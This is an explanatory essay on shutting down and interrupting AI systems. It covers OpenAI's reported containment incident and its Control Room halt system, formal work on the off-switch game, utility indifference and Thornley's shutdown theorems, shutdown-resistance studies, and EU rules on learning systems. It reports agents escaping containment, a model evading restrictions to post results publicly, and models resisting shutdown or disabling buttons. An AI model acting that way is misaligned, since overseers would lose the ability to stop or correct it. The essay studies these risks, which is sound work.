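People still decided whether to shut a model down, although The Next Web (2026) reported in September that OpenAI eventually aimed to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill then in committee in the US Congress, would let the homeland security secretary order a model shut down after certain incidents.

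A real incident soon tested the procedures. On 20 September an AI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been offline. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

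The run therefore continued for up to 168 minutes after the incident began, nearly 90 per cent of that time after a person had acknowledged the alert. A halt within 35 seconds of the acknowledgement would have stopped the run less than 19 minutes after the incident began. That might be quick enough for a research agent, but at Knight's rate of loss, 19 minutes would have cost about $190 million.

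Besides stopping this one run, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the company's November document *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, it investigated the cause and added blocks to two independent layers of its network defences.

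Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted OpenAI as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition leaves a lot to the company's judgement because it includes no test that the safeguards must pass. TechSpot reports more specifically that OpenAI would first validate its fixes and carry out more adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to defeat them. OpenAI would not resume training the model involved in the incident, and planned to start a new run instead.

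OpenAI restarted its paused research jobs gradually after the Hugging Face incident. It reviewed them one by one, let some resume under new controls and required changes to others. A significant number were still on hold in mid-August, and the company prioritised moving safety research to the new environments.

The halt system that OpenAI announced in November deals with the step that failed on 20 September. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, it works like this:

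1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to stop.
2. The next time that job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay happens because the software keeps recent permissions in temporary storage instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is working to shorten it. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the refusal happens in the shared machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into an experiment. This also largely solves the problem of the forgotten copy, at least for jobs that depend on that machinery, but it would not stop a copy running on somebody else's computers.

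The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do. Refusing further output cannot undo what a model has already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a model was told to post its results only to an internal channel. It spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions and then posted the results on a public website, and stopping it a second later would not have removed the post.

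### Permission that lapses

If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until the service returns. Engineers call this failing closed. With an ordinary off switch, by contrast, the system keeps running if the switch breaks.

Designers can give a system permission to run only for a limited time. The system stops when the permission expires, unless somebody or something renews it. Trains have long used a similar arrangement, in which the brakes come on if the driver stops pressing a pedal or responding to a signal.

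| What happens | Stop by command | Permission that lapses |
|---|---|---|
| The link to the controller breaks | The system keeps running | It stops when the permission expires |
| Nobody knows that a copy exists | The copy keeps running | It stops, if its machine enforces the permission |
| Nobody notices a fault | The system keeps running | It keeps running if renewal is automatic, and stops if a person has to renew and doesn't |
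| The renewal service fails but the system is sound | The system keeps running | It stops needlessly |

Control Room lies between the two columns. A job stops if the control system disappears, but continues if the control system works and nobody decides anything. Requiring a person to renew each job's permission would also stop jobs that everyone had forgotten about, but it would take a great many renewals.

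Shorter permissions stop the system sooner after the last renewal, but they also cause more accidental stops. If each permission lasts *T* seconds, the system can run for at most *T* seconds after the last renewal, but it needs 86,400/*T* renewals a day. If one renewal in 100,000 fails by accident, a system with one-minute permissions stops needlessly about once every 69 days, and one with one-second permissions about every 28 hours. At Knight's rate of loss, a minute of running costs $10 million and a second costs about $170,000. A trading firm would therefore have good reason to accept many needless stops, but a family with a thermostat would not.

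Letting permission lapse is also a problem when stopping the system is unsafe, as with a furnace in January. In such a case, it's better to let only part of the permission lapse. The learning program could lose its right to run the furnace while a separate device keeps the house above 5 °C.

### Stopping the actions, the learning, or both

A system that learns may have changed for the worse by the time anyone notices, and switching it off does not undo the change. This problem does not arise with a thermostat that follows fixed rules, because it works the same way after a stop as before.

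Take the learning thermostat, which moves its estimate of the warm-up time a tenth of the way towards each morning's measurement. Suppose the right figure is 30 minutes, but a broken sensor reports 90 minutes on five mornings in a row. The estimate rises to

90 − 60 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 55 minutes

and the furnace now lights 25 minutes too early. The owner can respond in several ways:

- Stopping the actions means turning the furnace off. This saves fuel today, but the estimate is still 55 minutes when the furnace comes back on. If the learning part keeps running and reading the broken sensor, the estimate may even get worse in the meantime.
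- Stopping the learning means freezing the estimate. It can't rise any further, but the furnace goes on lighting too early every morning.
- Rollback means restoring the estimate of 30 minutes from before the fault. If learning continues and nobody has repaired the sensor, however, the estimate is back up to 36 after one morning.

The owner needs all three: turn the furnace off if the house is overheating, freeze the learning so the problem can't grow, restore the old estimate, and only then start again with a working sensor. Repairing the sensor and letting the thermostat relearn would also work, but the estimate would take 31 mornings to come within a minute of the right value. Errors lasting that long would be unacceptable in a more dangerous machine.

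Companies sometimes use only one of these controls. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models, which it had not yet released. Rollback can be routine. In July 2025, a faulty code change disrupted one of OpenAI's models and ChatGPT's search function. The company reversed the change, and the disruption lasted about 20 minutes for the model and 35 for search, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). The engineers knew which change had caused the problem and had the previous code at hand.

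Both of these are harder with a learning system. The thermostat's owner can restore the estimate only if the machine has stored it. They also need a log of the readings to see when the sensor broke, because a version saved after three bad mornings already contains an estimate of 46 minutes. A rollback also discards what the system has correctly learned since the saved version, but an engineer with the log can repeat the learning using only the good readings.

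The stored version must also include everything the system can change, which for the thermostat is one number. An AI agent may have changed its weights, notes and tools, and restoring only the weights would leave the changes to its notes and tools in place. If the agent can rewrite its code or its acceptance test, the stored copies and the log must be kept where it cannot edit them. Choosing which of its many versions to restore is then a separate problem.

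Restoring an exact copy of an old version can still do harm if the system's environment has changed. Knight's engineers went back to code that had worked the week before, but the incoming orders were different. In September, OpenAI avoided having to choose which version to trust by abandoning the model and starting a new training run, which is the most thorough and most expensive form of rollback.

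### Interventions short of a stop

Many problems call for a milder intervention. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, focuses on interventions that temporarily change what an automated system does and then let it carry on by itself. He arranges them in levels, and his examples include a car that parks itself and a program that warns when industrial pumps are about to fail. Four entries in the table apply his definitions to cases he does not work out himself: the pump at level 2, the car at level 4, and both at level 5.

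| Level | Self-parking car | Pump maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interrupt | The driver halts the car until a group of small children has passed | The operator rejects a warning that a pump needs replacing |
| 2. Take over | The driver parks by hand to keep the car off the ground around a tree | The operator rewrites the repair order for this pump |
| 3. Change thresholds for a time | The driver makes the car turn back at a greater distance from this tree | The operator raises the pressure fluctuation that counts as a fault, for this case |
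| 4. Experiment | The driver tries several distances to see how the car responds | The operator checks whether correct warnings from the past would still have appeared with the higher threshold |
| 5. Influence future cases | The driver sets a greater distance for next week's parking in the same street | The operator raises the threshold for all future warnings about one type of pump |

Herrmann's scheme also has a sixth level, for changes that affect several connected processes at once, where people have to watch for side effects. For example, raising the threshold for pumps might also change when the plant orders spare parts.

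Each level requires something different of the driver. To interrupt the car, the driver only has to see the children and press a button. To take over, the driver must do what the machine was doing, which for parking means judging and correcting the car's movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds. To change a threshold, the driver doesn't need quick reactions but must understand how the car decides. If the car is about to roll onto the ground around the tree, Herrmann wants the driver to be able to tell whether its sensors missed the spot or its software misinterpreted their measurements, because each problem needs a different correction.

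An interruption can also be an experiment. Herrmann imagines a plant operator who deliberately ignores a warning to see whether the pump lasts a while longer. She learns something about how reliable the predictions are, and risks little because she has a spare ready and can replace the pump quickly.

All these interventions are temporary. The normal mode returns after a set time or a certain event, so nobody has to remember to switch it back on. With a lapsing permission, the system's freedom to act expires rather than the intervention. Herrmann's arrangement suits a parking car that is basically sound, but it would be dangerous for a system like Knight's, because the fault would resume as soon as the intervention expired. Herrmann also says that if people have to intervene repeatedly, they should reconfigure or replace the system instead.

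It's also harder to keep an intervention temporary in a system that learns. One heating controller learned from occupants' adjustments. If the parking car learned from interventions in the same way, a driver who stopped it once for some children might make it stop sooner everywhere. Designers can avoid this by keeping interventions out of the training data, or by letting the driver choose whether the car learns from them.

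### When people cannot afford to press the button

A stop button can work perfectly and still be useless because stopping would do too much damage. Suppose that a program runs the heating network of a city, and that operators suspect a fault. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *H* the harm it would do if the program kept running, and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

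*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*

Suppose the fault would cause €10 million of harm. In the program's first year, the staff still know how to run the network by hand and a stop costs €100,000, so they should stop the program once they think the fault is more than 1 per cent likely. Ten years later, those staff have retired, the city has removed the manual valves, and a stop would leave homes cold for days at a cost of €4 million. Stopping is now worth it only if the fault is more than 40 per cent likely. The stop button hasn't changed, and the program still meets both of ISO/IEC's conditions for controllability, but the operators need far stronger evidence before they can reasonably use it. Since evidence takes time to collect, dependence on the program also makes them slower to decide.

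*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation alone doesn't deprive people of control, because they may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In the city, this would mean keeping the manual valves and having staff practise with them every year. Both cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a city under financial pressure may well cut them first. It can also help to let operators shut down the program in one district at a time, because they can then act on weaker evidence than they would need to shut it down across the whole network.

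Stopping a system causes problems even in research, where it doesn't leave homes without heating. OpenAI acknowledged that meeting its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its most advanced work. It could accept them partly because the jobs it paused were its own.

OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a fault affected all of those models, stopping them would also remove much of the protection for the company's systems. To keep the option of stopping them all, OpenAI would need defences that work without them.

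## Why a system that learns may come to avoid being stopped

Knight Capital's software had no tendency to avoid being stopped, but a system that learns can develop one without anyone intending it. Interruptions change the experience it learns from, so it may learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. A system that plans ahead may also predict that it will score lower if someone switches it off.

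Researchers have studied both possibilities mathematically, mostly in small models where they can calculate the best behaviour exactly. When they write that a system "prefers" one outcome to another, they mean only that it reliably chooses the first, which doesn't require it to fear being switched off or to feel anything.

### How interruptions distort learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that uses reinforcement learning. It earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in, although its owner only wanted to keep it dry. In the same way, a robot could learn to disable the button that stops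 it.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to fix the problem by deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data is likely to introduce another bias. In this example, the remaining data would suggest that it never rains.

They instead treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. During the interruption, the robot follows a policy its designers supplied, such as standing still. A system is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still becomes optimal in the long run, however often people have interrupted it. "Optimal" here means as good as the best policy for a world in which nobody interrupts it again. The robot has to stand still when told to and also learn that going outside is the better job.

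Whether a system meets this definition depends on its update rule. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step it moves the relevant entry towards

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Sarsa, another standard method, moves the entry towards

reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

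Suppose γ is 0.9 and a trip has two steps: going out, which earns 0, and carrying a box, which earns 1. When it rains, the person makes the robot stand still for the second step, which earns 0. Q-learning values going out at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in any weather, because carrying a box is the best next action in its table. This is more than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot goes out. Sarsa averages 0.9 on dry days and 0 on wet ones to get 0.45, so the robot stays in.

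Orseau and Armstrong's correction to Sarsa changes one term. After an interruption, the corrected version uses the value of an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the value of the action the person forced on it, so the robot learns as if it had been free to choose.

The proof requires the button to fail occasionally at first. If every interruption took effect, the robot might never find out what reward it could get outside. The chance of failure must shrink towards zero, for example as *c*/√*n* after *n* visits to a situation. With *c* = 1, the button works 90 per cent of the time after 100 visits and 99 per cent after 10,000, which may still be too low for a robot near a cliff. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable from the start but slows the learning.

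The guarantee is also limited to the long run, and it assumes that the designers chose the right reward, but people may want to stop a system because its reward is wrong. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the guarantee extends to methods that adjust the policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classes one of these methods, policy gradient, as not safely interruptible, although a simple change can sometimes fix this. This matters because developers use policy-gradient methods to train language models.

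*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes how methods like Q-learning disregard the possibility that someone will change their policy, because they calculate as if they will always act optimally in future. Orseau and Armstrong proved that designers could give a weak form of this property even to an idealised agent far beyond any real computer, but the designers would have to build it in. A planning system with an ordinary objective may well take the off switch into account.

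### The off-switch game

A machine that pursues almost any fixed objective will usually achieve less of it if someone switches it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would do better by not disabling its off switch.

The machine in this model tries to maximise value for a human but doesn't know exactly what the human values. It can act at once, without asking the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to approve it or switch the machine off.

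Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. A faultless human would approve the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3

which is still much better than the alternatives. Now let the machine learn more about the human, until it puts the probability of the good outcome at 0.99:

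| Option | Value at first | Value after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless human | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time | 5.3 | 9.395 |

The machine no longer defers to the human who sometimes errs. If it deferred, the human would catch most bad actions, preventing an average of 0.19 in harm, but would also block some good ones, losing an average of 0.495 in benefit. With these payoffs, the machine stops deferring once it is more than about 97.4 per cent sure that its action is good. Learning has removed the uncertainty that made deferring worthwhile, although the human is no less reliable than before and what the machine learned may be correct.

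The stakes also matter. If the bad outcome were worth −100, acting would be worth 8.9 and deferring about 9.36, so the machine would defer even at 99 per cent. The result therefore depends partly on whether the machine has judged the worst case correctly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result behind the first column. If the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. A machine that is certain of the action's value defers only to a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version in which the human first communicates preferences to the machine. When the human's rationality is limited, the machine leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

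Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, give an exact boundary for a machine whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The machine defers as long as

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

where β measures how randomly the human decides. With σ = 3 and β = 1, the limit is 4.5, so a machine that expects the action to be worth 2 will defer. If learning halves σ, the limit falls to 1.125 and the same machine acts at once.

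But deferring isn't always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer its off switch to a toddler travelling alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result: if people make mistakes, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. In this approach, the machine obeys only as a way to serve the human, and it stops obeying when it calculates that something else would serve them better.

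Designers could try to keep the machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this would make it less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from. They also noted that in their model, the machine's only source of information is the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

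### When the machine is wrong, or knows something the human doesn't

The proof that the machine will defer assumes that it has the right kind of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error stops the machine from deferring. A safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth 2 − 52*x*, where *x* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The machine is properly uncertain about *x*, but in a tenth of cases a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine then values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends.

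An order to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty machine is uncertain about *x* but not about the formula, which contains the mistake. It treats the order as evidence about *x*, and it rates the risky action higher for either value of *x*. In the 5 per cent of cases where the machine is faulty and *x* is 1, the human loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. That is more than the human can gain on average from all the other cases together.

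Carey then considers a machine that is hard-coded to obey the shutdown order. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one instead. This policy is worth 1 when the machine is sound and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. Hard-coding is enough here because only one small part of the program has to be right, rather than everything the machine believes about human values. It fails if the faulty machine can bypass the point at which the human can order a shutdown.

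*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two further problems. One is that the machine may misunderstand the human's answer. Suppose an assistant called Rob wants to book a hotel for Alice and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. The advantage is so small that Rob does better not to ask if he mishears yes as no, or no as yes, slightly more than 1 per cent of the time.

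Neth also argues that the machine may not always value information. The off-switch result resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker expect to do worse. But the theorem applies only to an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Designers might prefer a cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a machine sometimes avoids information that might mislead it. Exact updating also generally requires more computation than real computers can do. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems follow decision rules of this kind, which is far from obvious for today's models.

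A machine may also have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human if each of them knows something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an assistant that has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

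| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which type of code it has. The human's best rule is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair can do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. This raises the average to 1.75, partly because the human can now infer from a request that the code is newer.

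Both players in this game want the same thing, so the human gains when the assistant doesn't ask. In reality, people often want an off switch because they aren't sure the machine shares their aims. The example shows that an assistant that defers more often isn't always better, but it gives no reason to trust a machine that has stopped asking. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less.

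### Machines that defer alone but not together

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several machines. In their main illustration, two countries each have an AI system for responding to cyber threats. The first number in each cell is the payoff to system A, and the second is the payoff to system B:

| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
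| **A is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A does best by waiting for its controllers, because waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 4. If B waits, A should wait too. But if A expects B to act, waiting is worth only 2 and acting is worth 3. The same is true for B, so both may act at once even though both would be better off if they waited. A developer who tested either system alone would find that it waited.

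The payoffs in that example are illustrative, but the effect doesn't require rivalry. Agrawal and colleagues formally model machines and a human who all receive the same payoff. They prove that machines that defer alone also defer together if the value of their combined actions is the sum of the separate values. Small departures from that sum can stop them deferring. With σ and β both equal to 1, a machine defers if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so a machine that expects 0.4 will wait. If the two actions together bring an extra 0.15, and the other machine acts, the first machine's contribution rises to 0.55 and it stops waiting.

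### The shutdown problem and utility indifference

In the off-switch game, the machine defers because the human's decision tells it something. Nate Soares and three co-authors had asked a different question in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*: could designers write acceptance of a shutdown into the objective itself? Carey summarises their requirements. A corrigible system should:

- shut down when someone presses the button
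- have no incentive to prevent people from pressing it
- have no incentive to press the button itself
- create other systems only if those also obey shutdown commands.

Designers also want the system to do its normal job well until someone presses the button, because otherwise a machine that does nothing would meet their other requirements.

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why the simplest solutions fail. Let U₁ be a score for doing the job and U₂ a score for shutting down cleanly. If the system just switches from maximising U₁ to maximising U₂ when someone presses the button, it has a reason to prevent that change beforehand, because it is still maximising U₁.

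The designers could instead give the system one combined objective that counts U₁ in futures where nobody presses the button and U₂ in futures where somebody does. If the system expects 100 from its job and 10 from shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the job goes badly and its expected value drops to 5, the system has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them.

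Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, removes the difference by adding compensation. If someone presses the button, the system scores

U₂ + (expected U₁ without a press − expected U₂ with a press)

In the example, the compensation is 90, so both futures are worth 100 and the system gains nothing by influencing the button. The compensation has to change with the system's prospects, because if it stayed at 90 after the setback, a press would be worth 100 and carrying on would be worth only 5.

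Even when compensation keeps up, it leaves the system indifferent to the button, with no reason to damage it but also none to protect it. Carey imagines a system that finds it can reuse the button's physical parts or computing resources for something else. Even a tiny benefit would be reason enough for the system to dismantle the button. The designers could tell the system to defer to the human whenever it is indifferent, but it would then defer every time its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, and would have little autonomy left.

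Some versions of the idea also make the system calculate as if nobody could ever press the button. The book's website points out that this gives the system a reason to frighten people whenever something goes wrong. If the system makes sure that every setback frightens someone into pressing the button, it will calculate that setbacks can't happen, because it has ruled out the press that would follow.

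*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) also proposes making shutdown the system's main goal, with an off switch placed where the system could reach it only by using abilities that its developers would consider dangerous. A system without those abilities would pursue a second goal, such as being helpful, while a system that had them would switch itself off. Conitzer acknowledges that the system might do harm to make sure it gets shut down. Developers might also respond to each shutdown by making the switch harder to reach, until it no longer protected anyone.

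### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether these difficulties come from particular designs or from something more general. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to make them press it. He proves three theorems from premises about the agent's preferences. A "lottery" is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a "trajectory" is one complete course of events.

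| Premise | What it requires of the agent | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what would follow at the next step and takes this into account now | 1 |
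| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between things it is indifferent between makes no difference to it | 1 |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X in place of Y | 1 |
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent | 2, 3 |
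| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between trajectories with the same score at every step and the same shutdown time | 3 |
| Patience | In the case considered, it accepts a lower score now for a sufficiently higher score later | 3 |

Under the *First Theorem*, an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and to cause a press if it prefers one. The theorem applies when interfering affects only the chance of a press and the agent loses nothing by interfering.

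An agent could escape this result if it didn't care either way, but the *Second Theorem* makes that difficult. Suppose an agent discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer, in both short and long trajectories. If it is indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with four, it must prefer a long one with five to that short one. With zero to five facts in each trajectory, there are 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. It has a preference in the other 30 or more, so it will often care whether the button is pressed.

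Thornley's *Third Theorem* is that a patient agent will give up something it values to influence the button. Suppose the fact-finder would give up 50 facts now for 101 at the next step. Thornley also assumes that it doesn't mind whether it shuts down now or after one more step with no facts. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. A more patient agent is more useful for long tasks, but it will give up more to interfere with the button.

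This proves that an agent that doesn't interfere with its shutdown must violate at least one premise, not that every useful agent will resist. Designers can therefore consider the premises one by one. The obvious one to violate is that the agent is indifferent to interfering. Designers could train it to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but Thornley doubts they could be sure the dislike was general enough. An agent that has learned not to block a person's way to the button may not have learned to avoid misleading that person. The dislike might also be too weak if the agent later saw an unusually large gain from staying on.

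### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley proposes giving up Completeness. He wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, meaning those in which someone presses the button at the same time. Between trajectories of different lengths, an agent would have a *preferential gap*, which differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. Someone who can't decide between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown will probably still be undecided if the accountant's salary rises by one dollar.

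The fact-finder could then prefer five facts to four when two trajectories are the same length, but have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one. It would have a reason to work well without having a reason to prolong its operation.

Real choices usually change several probabilities at once, so Thornley adds a second principle. Before choosing between two options, the agent compares them separately for each possible shutdown time. If one option is at least as good for every time and better for some, the agent prefers it, however likely each time is. In this example, the agent can leave the button alone or give up one unit to make an early shutdown less likely:

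| | Total if shutdown comes early | Total if shutdown comes late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total will block the button, because blocking makes the longer trajectory more likely. An agent that follows Thornley's principle ignores that advantage. It leaves the button alone, because doing so yields 1 rather than 0 in the shorter trajectory and 3 rather than 2 in the longer one.

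Thornley suggests training such an agent by giving it less reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, so that it learns to vary their length. He argues that this largely avoids the problems of training a general dislike of interference.

The second principle keeps the agent away from the button only if interfering carries a penalty. If the agent in Carey's example gained 0.1 by dismantling the button for parts, the totals for blocking would be 1.1 and 3.1. Dismantling would then be better for both shutdown times, so an agent following the same principle would do it. Designers would have to ensure that interfering always carried a penalty, or combine the proposal with training the agent to dislike interfering.

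The book's website is more pessimistic about corrigibility in general. It predicts that a trained willingness to accept changes would probably not survive in a much smarter system, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it. This argument applies most directly to an agent that compares all possible futures by one standard, which is the kind of agent Thornley wants to avoid. Whether his agents would keep their preferential gaps if they could rewrite themselves is a separate question.

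*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the system a small set of utilities and proves that they are enough for corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, then extends the result to several steps. As with Thornley's proposal, developers would still need a way to train real systems to behave like the ones in the proof.

### Shutdown tests and developers' rules

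Language models have no written formula for what they value, so the theorems can't directly predict what they will do. Thornley notes that some models have written that they want to avoid shutdown because it would prevent them from achieving their goals. But what a model writes about itself is weak evidence of what it will do, so researchers have also tested how models behave.

Agrawal and colleagues cite several studies in which AI agents refused to shut down so they could complete a goal. In one of these, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research observed this even after explicitly telling the agents to allow shutdown.

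Palisade and researchers at Google DeepMind disagree about how to interpret such results. A model may carry on because it has learned to remove obstacles to finishing a task, including a shutdown. It may also carry on because it received conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and prioritised the wrong one. If the model complies once the instructions clearly put the shutdown first, confusion about priorities probably explains much of the earlier behaviour, but if it still refuses, confusion is a less likely explanation.

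A developer can rewrite an ambiguous instruction in minutes but may have to retrain a model that ignores a clear one. This difference matters less to someone trying to stop a system in an emergency, who may not have time to word the order carefully.

Some developers now write acceptance of shutdown into their models' rules. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct requires its models to accept shutdown, and Anthropic's constitution includes a similar request to Claude. Under such rules, a model should stop even when it is confident that carrying on would be better, which is when the machine in the off-switch game stops deferring.

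The rules resemble Carey's hard-coded shutdown order, except that developers have to train them into the model, so Thornley's doubts about trained dislikes apply to them too. A model that accepts every shutdown in testing may have learned a general rule, or only how to behave in situations like the tests. Until developers can tell which, they also need a way to stop the model that doesn't depend on its cooperation, such as the refusal of further output in OpenAI's Control Room.

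## Limits fixed in advance on what a system may change about itself

People can limit how a learning system changes without approving every change. Before the system goes into service, its developer writes a plan that states which parameters may change, how far they may move, how to test each change, and which changes need new approval. The developer or a regulator approves the plan together with the system, which may then change itself within the plan's limits. In the earlier formula, the plan is part of φ because people set it in advance, and it limits the values θ can take.

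Take a diagnostic tool that looks for a lung disease in X-rays. It gives each image a score between 0 and 1, alerts a doctor if the score passes a threshold, and retrains itself every month on new cases. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | For the X-ray tool |
|---|---|
| What may change | The weights of the neural network and the alert threshold |
| How far | The threshold must stay between 0.3 and 0.5, and the structure of the network stays as it is |
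| How to test each change | On a stored set of X-rays, the new version must keep at least 99% of the previous version's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it finds |
| What needs a fresh approval | A different disease, a new type of scanner, or use on children |

EU product law, US medical device rules and the Pentagon's weapons rules all include some version of limits fixed in advance on what a system may change about itself. They differ most in who checks the limits and in whether planned learning requires a new check.

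### Planned learning under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as AI for screening job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements. *Article 43* of the Act requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". *Recital 128* lists as examples a change of operating system or software architecture, if it may affect compliance, and a change of intended purpose.

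Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The X-ray tool could therefore retrain every month under its plan, but its provider would need a new assessment before using it to look for a different disease.

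Often nobody outside the provider checks the plan beforehand. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, providers carry out the assessment themselves. The provider of a recruitment tool writes the plan, assesses it, and is the first to judge whether a later change falls within it.

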